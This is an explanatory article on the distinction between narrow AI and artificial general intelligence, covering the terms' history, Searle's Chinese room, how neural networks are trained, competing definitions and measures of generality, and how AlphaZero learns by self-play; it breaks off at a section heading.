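# Narrow AI and artificial general intelligence: the distinction, and whether systems that set up their own training blur it

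## What do "narrow AI" and "artificial general intelligence" mean?

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is software that does one task, or one family of similar tasks, such as playing chess or spotting tumours in X-rays. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that could do, or learn to do, roughly the range of mental work that people can. A chess program may beat every human alive, but unless programmers turn it into something else, it can't go on to learn cooking or tax law as a person can.

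Narrow AI and artificial general intelligence differ in breadth, usually called "generality", which is the range of tasks a system can do or learn, however well or badly it does any one of them. A narrow system can therefore be superb at its task. For example, IBM's Deep Blue played chess well enough to defeat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

People use "AGI" loosely. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, both said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society, which publishes the field's journal, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

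### Where the terms came from

The founders of the field wanted breadth from the start and had no special word for it. By general agreement John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence", in a proposal dated 31 August 1955 for a workshop at Dartmouth College, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence*. The proposal started from a conjecture that people could describe intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, was still predicting machines that would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

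The early programs were much less general than their names suggested. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver in 1957. It split a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until a simple rule of thumb could handle each one. It solved the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles in which letters stand for digits. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin object that these are not really general problems and that the program learned nothing. Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in the 1980s, instead sought breadth by having a large staff type common-sense knowledge into a database in formal logic. The result was useful, but Goertzel and Pennachin do not count it as a general intelligence either.

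The first well-known pair of labels came from philosophy and referred to views about computers, not to kinds of machine or their breadth. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind, meaning that it understands things and has other cognitive states.

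Searle accepted weak AI and attacked strong AI with the Chinese room thought experiment, in which he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions about it. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that a native speaker would take for good answers. He does everything that a computer running the program would do but understands nothing of the story, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. One reply is that the man is only a part, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese.

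Searle's question about whether a program has a mind does not depend on how many things the program can do. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues that answered questions about simple stories, such as one about a customer and a burnt hamburger, but he added that his argument would apply to any computer simulation of human mental life. The questions of whether a machine has a mind and whether it has broad abilities can also get opposite answers. McCarthy had written that even thermostats, which are about as narrow as machines get, can be said to have beliefs (Searle thought the remark fatal to strong AI as a science of the mind). And a machine could in principle do every job a person does while having no inner life. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat Searle's question as a separate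 axis from the ones they use to sort definitions of AGI.

The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on the military dangers of nanotechnology. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, wrote it for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He defined the term as covering machines that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military work, from managing a mine to planning a battle. He says such systems need not be "conscious", so the term has been separate from Searle's dispute since that first use.

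Gubrud's phrase did not spread. The term that did was coined separately, according to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* In about 2002, he and Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel told the same story in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, adding that he had thought the term lacked "pizazz". He learned of Gubrud's earlier use only afterwards.

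He dates the book's publication to 2005, but its copyright date is 2007. His date of about 2002 for the search for a title is more plausible, since one chapter has a postscript from July of that year. In the preface, the editors "christen" a body of research that had no name before. This is compatible with Gubrud having used the term first, because he had named a hypothetical machine and they were naming a field.

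The origin of "narrow AI" is less clear. Goertzel recalls that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used it as the opposite of "strong AI", by which Kurzweil meant something close to AGI. This makes Kurzweil an early and influential user of the phrase, but it doesn't show that he invented it. Goertzel disliked the pairing because the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which is needlessly dismissive of a chess computer like Deep Blue, and because Searle had already given "strong AI" another meaning. Goertzel describes that meaning slightly inaccurately, as the hypothesis that whatever behaves as if it has a mind should get the benefit of the doubt. Searle was attacking the claim that the program itself is enough for a mind, and he accepted that people would attribute a mind to a convincing robot until they found out how it worked.

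The term "artificial general intelligence" caught on partly out of frustration. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that researchers adopted it after Deep Blue because they felt that colleagues training machines on single games had lost sight of the original aim. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that divided the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else. Her complaint has some merit, because several of the narrow projects later helped the whole field.

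For Goertzel and Pennachin, an AGI can solve varied problems in varied settings and can "learn to solve new problems" that it did not know about when it was created. Gubrud's definition emphasizes the jobs that a system can take over. The difference matters because a system might do a thousand jobs and be unable to learn another. Goldfeder and colleagues find the same split in current definitions, some of which are based on what a system can do and others on what it can learn. They also deny that people are general at all. On their view, even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. Goertzel had already accepted part of this argument, writing that no real intelligence is totally general, though some are more general than others. Generality is then a matter of degree, with people as a convenient standard for comparison, and attempts to measure it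 formally start from this idea.

### How a system learns

Deep Blue's designers wrote most of its chess knowledge into it by hand. Most AI systems today get their abilities from training, usually of a neural network, which is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the results and passes a new number to the next layer. The weights and a few similar numbers are the network's parameters. A small network has thousands of parameters, and the largest have more than a trillion. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them until the outputs are useful.

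In supervised learning, people provide examples together with the right answers. Suppose that someone wants a network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. A photograph goes in as a long list of numbers, and a probability comes out. Say that the photograph shows a dog and the network gives "dog" a probability of only 0.30. A formula called the loss turns the mistake into a number. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer, here about 1.20, where a perfect answer would score 0. The computer then works out, for every parameter, the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Each parameter moves a small step the other way:

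new value = old value − learning rate × slope

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a slope of 2, a parameter of 0.500 becomes 0.498. After millions of parameters have changed together, the same photograph might get 0.31 for "dog" and a loss of 1.17. The gain is tiny, and training repeats the step many thousands of times on different photographs.

Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards instead of right answers. The system acts, its environment responds, and it occasionally receives a number called the reward. A chess program might receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but nothing for individual good moves. The learning rule makes choices that came before high rewards more likely in future. Because a single reward may follow forty moves without showing which ones helped, this usually takes far more experience than learning from labelled examples. Developers often combine the two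 methods. They train large language models first to predict the next word of existing text, which itself contains the right answer, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks that a person or a program can score.

### The eight parts of a training setup

Training changes the parameters of the cat-and-dog classifier. Someone has to decide nearly everything else about it before training starts. These decisions make up the training setup, which has eight parts.

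| Part | What it settles | In the cat-and-dog classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What counts as doing well during training | A high probability on the correct label, as the loss measures it |
| Environment | The world, real or simulated, that supplies experience and responds to actions | Hardly any: photographs arrive in random order, and no answer affects the next one |
| Data | The examples to learn from | 20,000 photographs with the label "cat" or "dog" |
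| Input format | The form in which the world reaches the system | 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 49,152 numbers |
| Architecture | The kinds of units and the connections between them | Layers that respond to small patterns anywhere in the picture |
| Learning rule | The formula that turns experience into changes in the parameters | The small step against the slope, known as gradient descent |
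| Hyperparameters | Settings that ordinary training leaves alone | A learning rate of 0.001, 32 photographs per step, ten passes through the data |
| Evaluation | How anyone judges the result | The share of correct answers on 2,000 other photographs |

The goal and the evaluation can differ, although they look like the same thing. If most of the dogs in the training photographs stand on grass, the network can reduce its loss by detecting grass. Test photographs from the same collection will not reveal this, but a photograph of a dog on a sofa will. Some of the other entries contain knowledge about the task that is easy to miss. For example, an architecture that treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears reflects its designer's belief that an ear is still an ear anywhere in the picture. Knowledge or assumptions that people put in before any learning are called built-in structure, and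 a system that seems to have learned everything by itself can contain a good deal of it. The environment plays a much larger role in reinforcement learning than it does here, since for a chess program it includes the rules of the game and an opponent.

Now suppose that the same person wants to tell oak leaves from maple leaves. The finished classifier can't do this, but the procedure that produced it can be reused with new photographs, labels and a new test, while the architecture, the learning rule and perhaps all the hyperparameters stay the same. A training method can therefore be much more general than any system it produces, and much confusion about narrow and general AI comes from assuming that a trained system is as general as the method that trained it.

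Goertzel once described narrow systems as ones whose program people must change for every new sort of problem. With machine learning, the person in the leaf example doesn't have to rewrite any rules, but still has to choose the goal, collect the data and decide what counts as success. Critics make a similar point about far larger systems. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview by the engineers' professional body, includes the argument that current models still depend on people to formulate the problem, choose the architecture and prepare the training data.

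Someone who takes up tax law does much of this alone. She finds the books, decides what to practise and notices her mistakes. A system that did the same would not necessarily be on its way to general intelligence, because it could in principle set all eight parts itself and still produce only classifiers of cats and dogs. Does it matter for generality, then, whether people or the system set them?

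## How can generality be defined and measured?

Researchers define generality in different ways, so the same system can be general under one definition but not under another. They disagree about which tasks count, how to combine results on many tasks into one result, and whether a system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them. Whether it matters for generality who sets up a system's training also depends on the definition.

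### A sum over every possible environment

The most ambitious definition tries to cover every kind of task. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives information and acts, such as a program or a person, and an environment is whatever responds to the agent. In their first example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up, winning both coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess 1 every time, but if the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Almost any game or problem can be described this way, with an agent that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.

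To get a single number, Legg and Hutter add up the agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with one term for each environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | One environment, including the rewards it gives |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1 |
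| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, on a fixed "reference" computer |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| Σ | "Add up all the terms" |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence (the letter is a capital upsilon) |

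There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers followed by 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

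Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 4 and 5 bits. A specialist is perfect in the first and useless in the others, while a generalist is mediocre in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.125 | 0.131 |

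The generalist wins only narrowly, and if its scores drop from 0.6 to 0.55, its total falls to 0.120 and the specialist is ahead. The choice of reference computer can also reverse the order, because the length of the shortest program depends partly on the language. If another computer could describe environment A in 2 bits instead of 3, A's weight would double and the specialist would win by 0.25 to 0.206. Legg and Hutter admit that they have no elegant solution to this problem, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference computer is simple.

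Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. It can only play chess, which has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. They rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought after each observation and usually repeats the best one. They intended this, since if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers stepped in. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run because it weighs up every environment consistent with what it has observed.

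No computer can calculate Υ exactly either, because no general procedure can always find the shortest program. Legg and Hutter therefore offered a definition and left the test for later. One could average an agent's results over randomly drawn environments, but Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test this way "is not straightforward".

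The weights are a deeper problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for doing so. A task that takes 1,000 bits to describe, about a line and a half of text, has a weight of roughly 10^−301. Describing the task of looking after a hospital patient would take far more bits, so its weight would be even smaller. An agent could therefore gain more from mastering one trivial game than from mastering medicine. The best defence is that nothing could score very highly without being a good learner, and that a good learner could pick up medicine too. This is plausible, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

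### Learning a lot from a little

Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by its results, so they would count an enormous table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it did well in enough environments. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks such a table has little or no intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", which is how well a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into new skills over some range of tasks. A system gets more credit when the new tasks are harder to work out from the old ones.

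Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, one after 20 hands of practice and the other after 20 million. If both began with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. If programmers had written the winning strategy into the first program, it would not count as more intelligent.

Chollet's main argument is that developers can produce skill at a task by supplying enough data. He imagines a program that stores situations with good responses to them and handles each new situation by looking up the most similar one. Given unlimited data, this program could beat any video game. It would still fail in any situation unlike those it had stored, and more data on the same game would not change that. High skill at a task the developers knew about in advance is therefore poor evidence of generality.

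Chollet puts systems on a spectrum by how much novelty they can handle. At the bottom is a noughts-and-crosses program that runs through every possible game and so never meets anything new. Next come systems that handle new examples of a familiar task, such as a classifier that recognises cats in photographs it has not seen. A household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would be more flexible, because its designers could not have foreseen everything it would find there. At the top are systems that cope with entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, living things were the only examples Chollet knew of. He uses "generality" to mean this top level across the range of human tasks, and concedes that it is "only 'general' in a limited sense".

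A task can also be new to a system without being new to its developers. If an engineer studies a puzzle from an IQ test, works out the trick and writes it into a program, the engineer has done the thinking. Chollet therefore wants tests whose tasks are new to both the system and its developers. In his view, any knowledge of the task that developers put into the training setup counts as help, and an examiner should allow for it before giving the system credit. A system that chose its own data and practice tasks would have had less help.

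Adjusting for the help a system has had is hard in practice, since someone has to estimate how much it knew at the start and how new each task was. Chollet's own tests, the ARC-AGI benchmarks, include some private problems so that developers can't prepare for them. But the tests cover only a few families of puzzles, which are a small sample of what people can learn.

### Scales for existing systems

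Other researchers have settled for scales they can apply now. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid whose two dimensions are performance and generality. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their description of performance as the "depth" of a system's abilities and generality as their "breadth". Performance is how the system compares with people at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level.

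The grid has six levels of performance, starting with "No AI". "Emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent" systems match the median skilled adult, "Expert" systems the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" systems the 99th, while "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes the grid and lists AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

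This grid measures performance much more finely than breadth, which has only two values. As Scientific American pointed out, Morris and colleagues also did not specify which tasks to use, how many a system must do well to be general, or how to establish the human standard. A system's breadth on the grid depends on the level of performance required. A system at the 95th percentile in translation, the 60th in accounting and the 30th in planning would be "Competent" at two of the three tasks but "Expert" at only one.

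Kasirzadeh and Gabriel split breadth into five grades, above a zero grade for systems that can't do anything. None of the four systems they graded got above the third of the five.

| Grade | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, such as a single game, with no carry-over even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
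| G.3 | Tasks in different domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| G.4 | Most domains of human mental work | None |
| G.5 | All human mental tasks | None |

The grades are easy to use but very unevenly spaced. G.3 covers everything from a system with a few unrelated skills to one that falls just short of doing most human mental work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave the fourth system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools, the same G.3 as ChatGPT-3.5, although they rated it higher on their three other dimensions: autonomy, effect on the world and the complexity of the goals it can pursue.

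Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology, which uses a century of test results to group human mental abilities into broad kinds. They define an AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. From the rest they made ten domains, each worth 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

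A percentage is convenient, but an average can hide a severe weakness. A system that was perfect in nine of ten domains but could store no new memories would score 90%, the same as one that scored 90% in all ten, even though the first system would remember nothing of the previous day's work.

Tests that work for people can mislead when used on machines. Legg and Hutter warned that using an IQ test means assuming that the test-taker is not just a collection of special tricks for answering common IQ questions. That is safe to assume about a person, but not about a computer program.

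Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, objects that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean a correlation rather than a number of abilities: people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025, and found that scores on eight benchmarks all rose and fell together. Among the 19 models with results on a set of five benchmarks, a single underlying factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards, which Krakauer interprets as growing specialisation.

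The fall is weak evidence, because the last group contained only four models. Some of the correlation must also arise because newer models are better at nearly everything, as Krakauer acknowledges. More importantly, a correlation across models does not measure how broad any one of them is. Programs that could do only arithmetic and spelling might still have perfectly correlated scores on the two.

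*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind grid, concludes that existing tests don't cover the full range of human thought or compare machines robustly with people. To address this, it proposes another list of mental abilities that an AGI should be able to match.

### Where the definitions part

Besides the split between doing and learning, Goldfeder and colleagues sort such definitions by the scope of the tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The five definitions differ in both respects.

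| Definition | Tasks that count | Doing or learning | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Anything a computer could simulate | Doing, in environments the agent does not know | One number, which nobody can calculate exactly |
| Chollet | Tasks within human experience | Learning | Efficiency at gaining skills |
| Morris and colleagues | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Doing | Six levels, each narrow or general |
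| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Human mental tasks | Doing | Five grades |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten kinds of mental ability | Doing | A percentage |

The distinction between doing and learning is blurry. Goldfeder and colleagues classify Legg and Hutter's definition as one about doing, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment loses reward until it understands that environment, so slow learners score lower. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks a general system should be able to do.

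Even so, the choice of definition can decide whether a system counts as general. An office program that does a thousand jobs but can't learn another is a good candidate for a general system on the DeepMind grid, but it has hardly any intelligence by Chollet's definition. A program that starts with very little knowledge but can master any new job after a week of practice would, on its first day, be a poor candidate on the grid and highly intelligent by Chollet's definition.

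Aguilera Briones (2026) concludes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the leading definitions measure different quantities. The paper's test case is the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under a definition based on task performance. One person chose and scored the definitions, so the exercise is only an illustration, but the two office programs show the same thing without any scoring.

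Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the word "general". They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead, a system that could learn to outdo people at anything people do and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. This avoids an endless checklist of skills, but they don't define "useful", so someone still has to decide which tasks matter.

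### Are people general?

One argument against the word "general" uses the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that any two procedures that search for the best solution to a problem perform the same when averaged over every possible problem, with all problems counting equally. Similar results hold for learning.

Suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to guess a third, and all eight possible sequences, from 000 to 111, are equally likely. The rule "repeat the last digit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, which is four of the eight. The rule "choose the opposite" is right for the other four. No rule can do better, because the sequences form four pairs that differ only in the third digit, and a rule that is right about one sequence in a pair must be wrong about the other.

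Goldfeder and colleagues infer that no AI can be good at everything. They also argue that people are not general, based on human limits of the kind Chollet had already collected. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route instead, they did worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. They can pack shapes in two dimensions and, with more trouble, in three, but are helpless in four. Chollet compares the mind to the body of a very fit person, who can run, swim and climb but would die at once on the surface of Venus. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, telling Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different abilities can get in each other's way. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are bad at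 long-term planning.

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, in a reply on X that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed. Hassabis and Musk argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Given enough time, memory and data, the brain could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain were roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they doubt, real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They say people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

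Neither argument gives a standard that can separate a general system from a narrow one. With unlimited time and memory, which Hassabis's standard assumes, an ordinary laptop could also compute anything computable, and nobody thinks this makes it generally intelligent. Counting all possible problems fails too, because any finite system can handle only a vanishingly small fraction of them, so by that count a person is no more general than a thermostat. The differences people care about are in how systems handle tasks that actually come up.

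The No Free Lunch theorem applies only if all possible problems are equally common, and in our world they are not. If the only digit sequences that ever occurred were 000 and 111, "repeat the last digit" would always be right and "choose the opposite" always wrong. The real world is less regular, but it has stable laws, so past events usually help predict future ones. Chollet makes this point when he calls the universe a specialised environment. Legg and Hutter likewise reject the objection that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible, because their measure gives more weight to simple environments.

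The theorem implies that no system can learn well without assumptions that suit its tasks. Some of these assumptions come from built-in structure, and a system that set up its own training would need them as much as any other system. The theorem doesn't show that a broad system must do worse than specialists on real-world tasks, nor does it set any particular limit on how many of those tasks one system can learn.

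Goldfeder and colleagues also make a separate argument about resources, that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. This works only if the tasks have little in common. A person who has learned to read doesn't have to learn again for law and for cookery. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and can do harm when they compete. Experiments are needed to find out how much structure real-world tasks share.

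### General at what?

If the tasks matter this much, perhaps a system can be general only relative to a list of them. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score the results and what resources the system may use. The term "human-level" does not specify these things, because people differ enormously in what they know and what tools they have.

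The proof relies on the fact that unless a system does equally well at everything, it does better at one task than at another. The system can pass the test for AGI if it meets only the first task, and fail if it meets only the second. Majumdar then shows that a less drastic change can be enough. Suppose that an AGI must succeed on at least 90% of the tasks it meets, and that a system succeeds on all of the usual ones. If a task that it always fails is added and makes up 11% of the total, the system is no longer an AGI, although it has not changed. Majumdar overstates the result by calling the necessary change "arbitrarily small". In this example the new task has to make up more than 10% of the total, and a system well above the threshold can still qualify after smaller changes.

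Chollet wrote in 2019 that general intelligence is a spectrum tied to a scope of application, and that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". Any average score for generality therefore depends on which tasks it includes, but it can still be useful, just as school grades are useful even though they would change with different exams. A claim of generality has to list the tasks it is based on, and it is more convincing if it still holds when the list changes.

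The three environments from earlier show how to check this. The specialist scores 1 in environment A and 0 elsewhere, so its average equals A's share of the total weight. The generalist's average is 0.6 whatever the weights, so the specialist wins only if A has more than 60% of the weight. Under Legg and Hutter's weighting, A has 57%, which is why the result was so close. With equal weights, the generalist wins by 0.6 to 0.33. Anyone who calls the specialist more general therefore has to argue that A matters more than the other two environments combined.

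Some real programs can play Go and do nothing else. They are narrow on all five definitions, and would be under any list of tasks that was not mostly Go.

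## Why is a program that masters Go or chess called narrow?

A program that masters Go or chess is narrow because it can't do anything else. This was obvious with Deep Blue and its hand-written chess knowledge. It is less obvious with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, because they learned by playing against themselves and almost the same method produced champion programs for several games.

### From written rules to self-play

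Deep Blue's design had two main parts, both of which Alan Turing had proposed for chess in 1952, as Plaat recounts in *Learning to Play* (2020). A search looked ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function scored each position it reached. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how this works in Stockfish, a later chess program of similar design. Experts chose features such as the pieces on the board, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, and the program multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If a pawn is worth 1, a knight 3 and an exposed king −0.5, a player who has won a knight for two pawns but exposed the king is ahead by 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. The designers also gave Stockfish a book of openings and a table of perfect moves for positions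 with very few pieces. None of this chess knowledge is useful in Go, which has no pawns or kings.

Go also has far more possible moves than chess, and for years the best Go programs played only at the level of strong amateurs. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search that samples promising lines of play and skips most of the others. It learned from human games and then improved by self-play, or training on games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

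DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. The program used no human games, although its designers built in the rules and some other knowledge of Go. After three days of training it beat its predecessor 100–0, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). In December 2017 Silver and colleagues presented AlphaZero, a more generic version that also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

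### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero has a neural network with two outputs. For any position s, it produces a list of probabilities p, one for each move, and a single value v, which estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Silver and colleagues write this as (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ stands for the network's parameters. These start out random, so at first both outputs are useless. Training then repeats a loop:

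1. In each position, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not examined before, and the network evaluates that position.
2. The search counts how often it tried each move. The shares of the total form a second list of probabilities, π, and the program draws its actual move from them.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules give the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
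4. The learning rule adjusts the parameters so that p moves closer to π, and v closer to z.
5. The updated network plays the next games.

Suppose that a chess position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and gives the position a value of 0.10, which is slightly better than even. The search now has to divide its simulations among the moves. It favours moves that have led to good positions, that the network considers likely, or that it has seldom tried. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give a formula for this. In slightly simplified form, the next simulation goes to the move with the highest score:

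score = average value + 1.25 × probability × √(simulations so far) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

After 100 simulations, the numbers might look like this:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.24 = 0.34 |
| B | 0.30 | 67 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36 |
| C | 0.10 | 3 | −0.10 | −0.10 + 0.31 = 0.21 |

B gets the next simulation. If the average values stay the same, then after 800 simulations A will have about 96 visits, B 696 and C 8, so π is 0.12, 0.87 and 0.01. The network alone would have chosen A, but looking ahead showed that B leads to better positions.

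Suppose that the program plays B and goes on to win, so z = 1. The loss is then:

loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result with the real one: (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81. The second compares the network's probabilities with those from the search. It multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds these up and reverses the sign:

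−(0.12 × log 0.60 + 0.87 × log 0.30 + 0.01 × log 0.10) = 1.13

The last term is a small penalty on large parameters, which can be ignored here, so the loss is 0.81 + 1.13 = 1.94. If training later brings the probabilities to 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05 and the value to 0.30, the two terms fall to 0.49 and 0.60, for a loss of 1.09. A single training step changes the outputs much less than this, and it uses 4,096 positions because the result of one game is weak evidence about any one position. A player can win from a bad position when the opponent blunders later, but over millions of games such errors mostly cancel out.

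The loop can start from random play because the search has one reliable source of information, the rules. When a simulation reaches checkmate, the rules determine who has won, whatever the network's estimate. The network can therefore learn to judge positions near the end of a game. The search can then use those judgements to evaluate earlier positions, and so on back towards the opening.

### What AlphaZero achieved

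Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps each in chess, shogi and Go. It overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after 4 hours; Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, after less than 2 hours; and AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol at Go, after 8 hours. The fully trained programs then played matches of 100 games at one minute per move.

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
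|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The comparison is not quite equal, because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips and Stockfish ran on ordinary processors.

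AlphaZero's training times are short only because of the hardware. Its 5,000 chips produced 44 million games of chess, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns from experience, and by that definition AlphaZero's results are much less impressive than its playing strength suggests.

### A separate network for each game

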